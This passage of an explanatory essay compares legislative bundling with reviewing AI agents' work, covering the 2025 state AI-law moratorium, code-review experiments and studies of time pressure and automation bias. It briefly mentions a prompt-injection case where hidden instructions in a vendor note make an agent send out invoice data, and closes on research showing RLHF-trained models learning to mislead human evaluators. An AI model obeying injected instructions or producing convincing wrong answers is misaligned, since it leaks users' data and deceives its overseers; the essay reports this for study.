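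The proposer can still pass everything by cutting each policy in half and pairing halves of different policies. One bill contains half of education and half of gun control, another contains half of education and half of taxes, and the third contains half of gun control and half of taxes. Each bill is worth +0.5 to two voters and passes 2–1. Every voter ends up at −1, the outcome they would all have rejected as a single bill.

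Smaller units therefore do not by themselves protect voters if the proposer decides what goes into each one. Câmara and Eguia prove that when voters rank the policies in the same order, and a few other conditions hold, no voter is made worse off by a rule that limits the proposer to one bill. This is an argument for omnibus bills, which combine many measures.

The trick doesn't work on a single, fully informed reviewer who can value each part separately, because that reviewer approves only units worth at least 0, and those can't add up to a loss. It could work on a team in which any one colleague's approval is enough. In another of Câmara and Eguia's examples, either of two voters can pass a bill. The proposer splits a popular policy between two bills and adds a different unpopular measure to each. Each bill passes with the vote of whoever dislikes its unpopular measure less. The voters end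 up with −0.2 and −2, although both could have had 0 by rejecting everything.

Bundling can also sink proposals that would have passed. In an extreme case from The Wall Street Journal's *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (2025), a committee agrees with the proposals in 10 of 11 policy areas but votes against all of them when someone groups them into three well-chosen bills. Or suppose each of three proposals is worth +2 to two voters and −5 to the third, with a different loser each time. Each would pass 2–1 alone, but the package is worth −1 to everyone and fails unanimously. That may be the better result, since each proposal hurts one voter more than it helps the other two combined, and separate votes don't take into account how strongly people object.

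### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives considered the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill of about 1,000 pages. Two of those pages contained a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI.

House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to pass the bill by Memorial Day, at the end of the month. CBS News reported that House leaders released 42 pages of changes late on Wednesday, 21 May, to win over reluctant members. At about ten minutes to midnight, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the House took up the terms for debating the bill. Under these terms, the changes counted as already adopted and the bill as already read, and members had two hours for debate. Members could move once to send the bill back to committee, but could not vote separately on the AI clause.

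The House passed the bill the next day by 215 votes to 214 (House Budget Committee, *Chairman Arrington Celebrates House Passage of One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2025). On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote that she "did not know about this section" and would have voted no if she had. Several Democrats told her, some of them swearing, that she should have read the bill (Washington Examiner, 2025).

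If Greene's account is right, her vote was a wrong approval. The bill passed by one vote, so her switching to no would have defeated it, though its leaders might well have dropped the clause to keep her support. Representative Mike Flood told a town hall meeting that he had not known the bill limited judges' power to punish people for contempt, and that he too would have voted no if he had, according to *After Muscling Their Bill Through House, Some Republicans Have Regrets*.

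Greene gave more than one explanation. Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill* quoted her as saying that members got the full text only shortly before the vote. FOX 13's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* reported that she had trusted her Republican colleagues. MeriTalk reported that she told a hearing she had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security". More time would help a member who wanted to read the text and couldn't, but it may do little for one who wouldn't have read it anyway. Representative Griffith of Virginia said during the midnight debate that he had read both the bill and the late changes, so reading it all was evidently possible for at least one member.

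Relying on colleagues is also a sensible way to divide up a long document. At two minutes a page, one person needs more than 33 hours to read 1,000 pages, while 20 people reading 50 pages each would finish in under two hours. But readers only warn the others about things they find objectionable. Many Republicans supported the AI clause, so they had no reason to warn their colleagues about it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the clause from a ban into a condition for extra federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who opposed it, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted certain state laws. That deal collapsed during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, and Blackburn joined an amendment to remove the clause. The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July, with only Senator Thom Tillis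 against. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, the House agreed 218–214, and President Trump signed it on 4 July.

The ban passed the House as part of a bundle but lost 99–1 when senators voted on it separately. These votes don't isolate the effect of bundling, because the chambers have different members and were considering different texts. The Senate also voted after weeks of publicity, during which 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general came out against the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

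The 99–1 result also exaggerates how unpopular the policy was. Cruz, its sponsor, voted to remove it, as did Senators Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno, who had defended it to NOTUS after Greene's statement. With the deal gone, supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. Sentinel Colorado reported that Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not withdrawn. The House never voted on the clause alone, so nobody knows how it would have done there.

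Senators were also "racing against the clock" to finish before the 4 July recess, according to Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025). They still removed the clause, which at least shows that a hurried chamber can reject part of a bill when its members know about that part and can vote on it separately.

### Omnibus bills and the leaders who assemble them

Omnibus bills like this one are a normal part of lawmaking in Congress. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) studied their growth since 1950 and found that they peaked in the 1980s at about a fifth of major legislation. A typical omnibus bill has a core that most members want, such as a budget. Party leaders decide what to attach to it, and debate tends to focus on the core.

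Leaders can also control when members see the text. Senator John McCain said that the 1998 budget bill became available only the day before the final vote, "scattered in pieces around the Republican cloakroom". Senator Robert Byrd said that only God knew what was in it.

Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law, whereas most ordinary bills fail. A measure attached to an omnibus bill is therefore very likely to pass, but this doesn't prove that members were fooled or forced into voting for it. Leaders try to build bills that will pass, and may leave out anything likely to cause a defeat. Some attached measures are also compromises that members understood and wanted.

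Krutz judges omnibus bills favourably overall, because they help Congress pass laws that would otherwise stall. Both parties have used them this way. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Democrats attached environmental protections that Republicans opposed, and after 1995 Republicans used the same method to move environmental policy in the opposite direction.

The House sometimes has members vote separately on two or more measures, then combines those that pass into one bill without another vote. Meinke (2016) examines these procedures in *Bifurcated Rules in the House of Representatives*. Members can reject one part and keep another, but the Senate receives a single bill.

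### Single-subject rules

Most US states have tried to ban bundles directly. Briffault counts 43 state constitutions with some kind of single-subject rule. New Jersey adopted the first general one in 1844, amid public anger about hasty and sometimes corrupt lawmaking. Ohio's rule, which is typical, limits each bill to one subject and requires the title to state it clearly. A few states apply the rule only to certain kinds of bill, such as those that spend money.

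The rule is meant mainly to spare legislators from having to accept something they oppose to get something they want, and to make bills easier to understand so that no provision passes unnoticed.

It is hard to decide what counts as one subject. Michigan's supreme court observed that practically any law could be divided into several bills. Pennsylvania's supreme court pointed out in 1895 that any two subjects can look like one "if the point of view be carried back far enough". A tax on petrol and a subsidy for buses are the same subject if the category is transport, but not if it is taxation. Google's advice to make each code change "one self-contained change" has the same problem, since "improve the login system" could cover the refactoring, the library update and the month-long logins.

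The Senate has a related rule, the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of certain budget bills. The AI ban showed that careful drafting can satisfy it. Cruz's broadband condition tied the ban to federal spending, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that it complied.

State courts have mostly been reluctant to strike down laws under single-subject rules. Maryland's courts had found two violations in 139 years by 1990, and Minnesota's had found five in 148 years by 2005. Successful challenges have become more common in recent decades and have overturned laws on guns, abortion and school vouchers. Outcomes are hard to predict, however.

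A small number of violations in court records could mean either that legislatures obey the rule or that courts don't enforce it. A better test would compare similar legislatures with and without the rule, counting how many unrelated provisions each one passes. Briffault concludes from history and case law that the rule has not achieved its aims and probably won't. He also warns that strict enforcement could prevent useful compromises.

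### Minimum reading periods

Another reform from the same era, the reading period, requires a bill to wait a set number of days before the vote. This gives legislators, journalists and affected groups a chance to find an unwelcome provision in time to object. Unlike a single-subject rule, a reading period doesn't require anyone to decide which provisions belong together.

A reading period does not help against a rider that everyone has already seen. It also works only if people use the time and the legislature follows its own rule. A waiting period that the majority can waive is weakest when the majority's leaders are in a hurry. For the 2025 budget bill, the House waived all points of order (members' objections that the chamber is breaking its rules) against considering the bill, so the majority had removed most procedural objections in advance.

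If every last-minute change restarts the waiting period, a trivial correction can delay an urgent bill, but if no change does, leaders can publish a harmless draft early and add the controversial parts at the end. At two minutes a page, the 42 pages of late changes in 2025 would take almost an hour and a half to read, and longer for anyone who had to look up the passages being changed.

It is much harder to say how far reading periods improve decisions. Greene's case suggests that publicity can expose an unnoticed clause, but most of that publicity came after the House had voted. To show that a waiting period works, researchers would need to compare similar bills from before and after a legislature adopted one, and check whether members find more problems before voting or just cast the same votes later.

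### From legislators to reviewers

Legislators represent people with competing interests, and bundling proposals may be the only way to get them to agree. A reviewer working alone has nobody to trade votes with, and a coding agent doesn't need a concession in return for fixing a bug. If the agent also makes an unwanted change, it may have misunderstood the task. The setter model fits better when someone is deliberately using the agent for their own ends, as when the attacker hid instructions in the vendor's note to get the raw invoice data sent out.

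The reviewer of a pull request can also usually send it back and ask for the rider to be removed. In the first example, removing the rider would raise the value of the work from +6 to +10, so the request is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 4, as it probably would on a quiet afternoon. An hour before a release, the delay may lose far more, and the reviewer then has little more choice than a legislator who can only vote yes or no on the whole bundle.

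## Experiments on splitting code changes

A reviewer must notice a rider before asking an agent to remove it. Experiments with seeded faults can test whether splitting a change helps people notice problems.

Most of the experiments below date from before 2025, and human programmers wrote the code under review. The results are evidence about how people read code, but they don't show how many mistakes current agents make or what kinds of mistakes those are.

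### One tangled pull request or two separate ones

Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a Java version of an arcade game, a program of about 3,000 lines. Each participant first added three small features to get to know the program.

The change under review covered about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and refactored a method that all the enemies used. The researchers chose this combination because professional developers had described a refactoring mixed with a new feature as the hardest kind of tangled change to review. They planted three faults in the code. Half the participants received the whole change in one pull request, and the other half received the new behaviour and the refactoring in separate pull requests. Nobody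 had a time limit.

| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults found (out of 42) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and only the difference in false alarms meets that standard.

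A false alarm was a comment reporting a fault that didn't exist. For example, one reviewer of the tangled change objected that a loop never used a certain variable, when the variable set how many times the loop ran. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with separate pull requests looked up more of the surrounding code before commenting, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. Three of the six false alarms on the tangled change came from people who worked out its purpose and then judged it without checking the surrounding code, although the same shortcut also led to eight of the 20 correct finds.

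The false-alarm result is fragile because it rests on a difference of six people against one, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for just the first three rows of the table would require a p-value below 0.017. The participants also wrote comments without having to accept or reject anything, so the experiment didn't count wrong approvals or wrong rejections. A false alarm might lead to a wrong rejection, or it might only take the programmer a few minutes to explain.

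The groups found similar numbers of faults, but the experiment can't rule out an effect of splitting on detection. With only 14 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 fewer faults per person to 0.4 more. The tangled group found an average of 1.4, so the experiment could easily have missed a 25% improvement. The third fault added almost no information because only one person found it.

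The experiment provides even less evidence about length. Both groups read the same 100 lines in a single session, so splitting separated the changes by purpose without reducing how much each person had to read. That length is also within Google's rule of thumb for a single review. Splitting might help more with 800 lines, where a reviewer has much more to keep track of.

An earlier study was more favourable to splitting. Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, inspected 453 changes to open-source programs and found that up to 29 percent mixed several purposes. They then wrote software to separate such changes automatically and tested it with students. According to di Biase and colleagues, the students did better on review tasks with the separated changes and took about the same time.

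The two studies agree on review time, and their other findings may not conflict. Tao and Kim's tasks tested whether people understood a change, not whether they could find faults in it. Di Biase and colleagues also asked participants what the change was for, but both groups answered well, which left little room for splitting to improve the score.

### Small changes and large ones

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) varied the length of the change. Each participant reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor for programmers, with no time limit. Fifty people finished, nearly all professionals, and half of the fifty took more than 84 minutes.

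| Change | Lines shown | Average review time | Lines per minute | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 4 | 59% |
| Large, with complex logic | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 9 | 35% |
| Large, mostly a refactoring | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 21 | 35% |

The three changes contained different faults, some harder to spot than others, so the overall shares can't be compared fairly. The researchers therefore put one type of fault into both the small change and the 490-line change. The small change let users rearrange columns in a list of files, and one line passed the column's old and new positions in the wrong order. The 490-line change contained two faults of this type.

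Of the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change before the other large one, 19 had found the swap in the small change. Nine found the first swap in the 490-line change, and eight found the second. Nobody in this group who missed the swap in the small change found one in the 490-line change. This is good evidence that people are more likely to miss the same type of fault in a longer change.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain much of the drop. It could have contributed, because the small change always came first and participants seemed to tire, spending an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. But people who reviewed the 490-line change last found the first swap ten times out of 25, about as often as those who reviewed it earlier.

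Another 37 people gave up during the large reviews. On average they had done worse than the others on the small change, so a more typical group might have missed even more faults in the large ones. The three changes contained 22 faults in about 750 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers who rarely find faults may search less carefully than people who keep finding them.

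Baum and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop. Reviewers may be unable to keep enough of a large change in mind, or they may put less effort into each line. To investigate the first, the researchers tested the working memory of 45 of the participants. Working memory is the short-term storage people use while thinking. Participants had to remember letters while doing arithmetic.

People with higher scores found somewhat more of the faults that required combining information from different parts of the code, such as the swaps. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match, and about zero for other faults. If overload had caused the drop, people with low scores should have had the largest drop on the longer changes, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

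The other explanation fits the reading speeds. Participants got through the 490-line change about five times as fast as the small one, and the people who spent longest on their reviews tended to find the most faults. This doesn't prove that slower reading would have helped, because the slower readers may have been more motivated. The number of lines is also only a rough measure of difficulty. The 490-line change was more than twice as long as the 233-line one, yet reviewers found the same share of faults in both.

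These results support keeping changes short, and they come from an experiment, unlike the Cisco advice on lines per review, which is based on records. But Baum and colleagues compared different changes and never split a large one. At the pace of the small review, 490 lines would take about two and a quarter hours. A team that splits the work into 16 small pull requests and allows that much time could reasonably expect reviewers to find more defects. If the reviewer still has only 24 minutes for all 16, nothing in the experiment suggests that splitting would help.

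### The order of files

Reviewers also pay unequal attention to the files within a pull request. Tools such as GitHub list them alphabetically, and most people start at the top.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers are more likely to miss a fault in the last file than in the first. They asked 106 participants to review a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each, without mentioning that it contained two seeded faults.

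One fault was in a shop's discount rule, which left out level 2 members even though the documentation listed 10 percent off for levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply a second multiplier to the cost of shipping to the UK. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last. The researchers swapped those two files for the rest.

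| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this fault was harder to see because the reviewer had to compare the code with its documentation, whereas many programmers have learned to look for a missing `break`. They didn't test this explanation. Participants also had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

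The paper reports that the odds of finding the discount fault, meaning the ratio of finds to misses, were 64 percent lower in the last file. The chance of finding it fell from 61 to 36 percent, a drop of about two-fifths. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) incorrectly describes the result as a 64 percent lower likelihood of finding the fault.

People are poor judges of this effect. After the experiment, 73 percent of participants said the file's position had not affected whether they found the discount fault. But in a survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 64 percent were worried or unsure about missing bugs because of the default order. Neither figure measures how many faults people miss.

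Project records show a much weaker pattern. In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), the same three researchers looked at 756,814 cases in which a file appeared in one pull request and changed again in a later one. They counted the first review as missing a fault if the next pull request to change the file fixed a bug in it. This happened to 56.7 percent of files in first position and 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth.

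The measure is crude, since it counts more than half of all files as faulty and a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier review. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of size, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file. The experiment avoided these problems by moving the same fault between positions, but it used only two faults.

Baum and colleagues tested a different kind of ordering in their large changes, placing related pieces of code close together or far apart. When the changes to each file were kept together, reviewers found a median of 8.7 faults an hour with related pieces close together and 5.5 with them far apart. Only 18 people took part in that comparison, and the difference could have been chance. When the researchers also allowed pieces of the same file to be scattered, placing related code close together gave a higher median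 but a slightly lower average. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether grouping related code helps.

Splitting five files into five pull requests would put each file at the top of its own list. That could help if reviewers start to skim towards the end of a list. It would help less if they tire over the whole session, since they would still read the fifth pull request last. We can't tell from Fregnan and colleagues' experiment which of these happens. They suggest showing the most critical files first, which should help in either case if someone can identify them.

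### Adding AI-written patches to a review

Reviewers can also have more to check when a tool adds material to a change they are already reviewing. Meta built a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch, a small code change intended to fix the problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of the tool's effect on review time.

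The first trial ran for five weeks in late 2024 and compared reviews without AI patches to reviews that showed patches from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the patches, changes spent 5.5 percent longer in review, including time waiting for a reviewer. Reviewers spent 6.7 percent longer looking at each change according to the paper's table of results, though its text gives 5.5 percent for this too.

Engineers said they felt they had to check the patches before accepting a change. Reviews took longer when more patches were displayed, even if the reviewer looked at them without accepting or rejecting any.

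In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers saw them only if they chose to. The programmer who wrote the code still saw them. The difference in review time almost disappeared. Changes spent 0.4 percent longer in review and reviewers looked at them for 1.2 percent longer, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Collapsing the patches saved time because reviewers had less to check, and programmers still used them. They applied patches for 10.5 percent of the comments that the tool classified as fixable, compared with 10.7 percent in the first trial. The reviewers' extra checking in the first trial therefore had little visible effect on how many patches were applied, though it could have affected which ones, for instance if a reviewer warned a programmer about a bad patch. Maddila and colleagues measured time and acceptance but did not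 count faults, so the trials can't show whether the extra checking caught any.

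## Experiments on time pressure and reliance on machine advice

Reviewers at Meta took longer when they saw AI patches because they felt they had to check them. A reviewer in a hurry may accept a patch without checking it, since that takes almost no time.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide on twelve changes from an agent. The agent describes each one as safe and is right about nine times in ten. Reading a change takes five minutes, and approving it on trust takes a few seconds. The reviewer can read all twelve in an hour, but only six in half an hour. If they approve the other six on the agent's word, they will let through 0.6 faulty changes on average. Rejecting all six would avoid those errors, but it would hold up about five good changes, and the reviewer might have to explain each rejection.

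Time pressure could also affect people who do look. People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think, which psychologists call anchoring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that hurried people stop adjusting sooner, which leaves them closer to the machine's answer.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure, while others found less. Time pressure may reduce reliance because someone who has already reached an answer can save time by keeping it instead of considering advice.

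### Measuring reliance

Researchers often ask people for the same judgement twice, once without the machine's advice and once with it. If the answer is a number, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40 percent, and the pathologist settles on 30 percent, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

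Rosbach and colleagues use a version that always falls between 0 and 1. With F for the final answer, I for the initial one and A for the advice, it is

$$R=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}$$

This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist scores 0.25 whether they move from 20 percent to 25 percent, towards the AI's 40, or from 20 percent to 10 percent, away from it.

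Giving advice a high weight can be right. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best answer is halfway between theirs. Researchers can identify harmful reliance by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement for wrong advice. These cases are closer to automation bias, because the person had enough evidence to answer correctly without the machine.

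Many experiments count how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, calls this over-reliance, and calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance. When people review an agent's work, these correspond to wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The count needs only one answer per case, but it includes errors that people would have made without the advice.

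### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

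| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The increase in weight was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Estimates were somewhat less accurate under the countdown, but its overall effect on accuracy was not significant (p = 0.19). The researchers did find a significant decline in accuracy in the round without AI (p = 0.045), but they tested for a change in one direction only. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

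The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent tumour cells, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. People abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in about 7 percent of all AI-assisted estimates, equally often with and without the countdown. This error is only possible when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, so the rate among those cases was higher than 7 percent. Across both conditions, people abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and corrected 29 wrong ones after good advice. The AI still reduced the average error, presumably because it improved many estimates without moving them across the threshold.

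When people abandoned a correct judgement, their final estimates were off by an average of 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common. The evidence for greater severity is weak because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

The increase in weight is also less certain than its p-value implies. People's estimates can change over two weeks even without advice, and the formula counts any change as a response to the AI. If hurried estimates vary more, the measured weight could rise without people trusting the AI any more. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how much of the change was ordinary variation.

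Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had already published most of these results, with weights of 0.49 and 0.55, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The 2026 paper extends that one and uses the same 28 people and 560 AI-assisted estimates, so the two count as one experiment. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) appear to use the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, since the number of people, the number of images and the procedure match. They found that people gave more weight to the AI's estimate when it was close to their own mistaken first estimate. Time pressure weakened that tendency even as overall reliance rose.

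### Advice before or after a first judgement

Swaroop and colleagues recruited people online to prescribe medicines to fictional aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them, which was all the information needed to find the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

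In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the advice first followed imperfect recommendations 51 percent of the time without timers and 56 percent with them, which was not a significant difference. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, so the two kinds of block were hard to compare.

The second experiment avoided this problem by having each of its 316 participants work for 20 minutes either with timers or without. The timers recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer.

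| | Imperfect advice followed, no timer | Imperfect advice followed, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

This time, the timers significantly increased reliance on imperfect advice among people who saw the advice before answering (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, these people also followed it more often than people who answered first (p = 0.04). The timers raised the rate by 18 points in the advice-first group and 8 points in the answer-first group, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

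Accuracy scores fell by only about three points in both groups, because a second-best medicine earned half marks and the 18-point rise applied only to the 40 percent of puzzles with imperfect advice, which made it a change in about 7 of every 100 puzzles overall. Among people working without AI, accuracy fell from 66 percent to 51 percent under the timers. Hurried people therefore benefited more from the AI overall, even though they copied more of its mistakes.

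Asking people to answer before they see the advice also slows them down. At the speeds in the table, a hurried person who sees the advice first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and follows about seven imperfect recommendations. A hurried person who answers first finishes about 22 puzzles and follows about four. Whether making about three fewer of these mistakes is worth finishing about seven fewer puzzles depends on how much harm a mistake does.

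Swaroop and colleagues built on Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which found that people over-relied less on an AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Later studies complicate that result. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared asking people reading X-rays for a diagnosis first with showing them the AI's advice first. Asking for a diagnosis first didn't lengthen the task, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that experts who have put effort into their own answer may pay less attention to the AI, even when it is right. They also describe an experiment in which Cao and colleagues separately shortened the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to reconsider it. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI. Less time to reconsider usually reduced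 it, perhaps because hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues found that giving people more time to make AI-assisted decisions weakened their anchoring on the machine's answer and let them use more of their own knowledge.

A developer reviewing an agent's pull request could also make a first judgement. Before opening the login refactoring, they might write down that shoppers should notice no difference. A line of code that keeps shoppers logged in for a month would then contradict that note. These experiments didn't test such partial judgements. Working out the whole change independently would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

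### Easier checks and higher stakes

If people skip checks because checking takes too long, making it quicker should reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes that people solved with help from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer sufficiently easier to verify. For instance, a person can trace a highlighted route through a maze. An explanation that only makes an answer sound more convincing doesn't save any checking time.

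In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested explanations that were much harder to verify. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. Some saw only the verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify a verdict from a different program, and it could have justified the opposite verdict just as readily.

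Everyone worked under three payment schemes in turn. The basic scheme paid 50 cents for each correct answer. A second scheme also deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The time limit slightly lowered accuracy. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, the limit significantly reduced both the share of mistakes they corrected after good advice and the share of correct answers they kept after bad advice. Simple deference to the AI would not explain both declines. People also worked faster than they had to, taking an average of 20 seconds when they had 30.

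The threat of losing money made people slower but hardly more accurate. They spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the advice. The extra time may have helped so little because people normally spot fake reviews only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the AI was right about just half of the reviews in the experiment. Taking more care is more likely to help a code reviewer, who can run the program and see whether it works.

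In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also varied time pressure and rewards. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, many of them with access to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Of the other two experiments, one added time pressure and the other added payment and feedback on each answer. Wrong answers still lowered accuracy in both, although the researchers think payment and feedback may have weakened the effect.

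### From quick judgements to agent work

Most of these judgements took less than a minute or so, about as long as responding to an action prompt. But a pathologist who disagrees with the AI can enter another number, whereas a developer who rejects a command may stop the agent's work. The developer often has no alternative answer, and the prompt may leave out the evidence that would reveal a problem. Time pressure could therefore push people towards approval more strongly with agents than it did in these experiments.

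Other differences could make the effect smaller. People solving puzzles about aliens have little to lose from a mistake, and many participants were online workers without relevant expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When participants saw an AI's label that was wrong, practising tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and online workers 76 percent. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants gave the AI less weight. But neither analysis tested whether time pressure affects experts less.

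Reviewing a pull request is much less like these tasks, because it can take an hour, involve many related files and have a deadline that matters to the reviewer. A 20-minute experiment also can't show how people respond to prompts over a long working day. None of the researchers varied how much a person had to accept at once, so their results don't establish whether smaller approval units would protect a hurried reviewer.

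Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, came closer to agent work. They had 40 freelance developers build web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Software recorded what the developers did and divided it into steps. A language model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

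$$\text{offloading score}=\frac{m-n}{m}$$

Here n is the number of steps the developer took and m is the estimated number they would have taken without AI. A developer who took 100 steps instead of an estimated 150 would score 0.33.

Developers with one hour scored an average of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those with four hours (p = 0.018). They also used the AI's output with little or no change in 26 percent of the classified interactions, compared with 12 percent for the four-hour group, and rejected it in 16 percent, compared with 23 percent.

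These results suggest that a deadline measured in hours can also increase reliance, but Padmakumar and colleagues ran the experiment to validate their score. They assumed from earlier research that hurried people rely more on AI, and treated the gap between the groups as evidence that the score works. The gap is weaker evidence about time pressure itself, especially because more familiar measures did not differ significantly. For example, AI-written code made up 15 percent of the total with one hour and 5 percent with four, but with so few developers that difference could be chance (p = 0.072). The share of steps involving AI did differ significantly, at 16 percent and 10 percent (p = 0.03).

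The researchers also didn't count how often developers accepted faulty code. Some of the extra reuse may have been a sensible way to finish on time. A developer with an hour to build an application has good reason to accept working code that they might rewrite to their own taste if they had three more hours.

### Training on hurried approvals

A wrong approval can affect later work if developers use it to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people approve answers that look right but aren't, training can lead the first model to produce more of them.

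In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. After training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by roughly 18 to 24 percentage points, but the models were hardly any more likely to be right.

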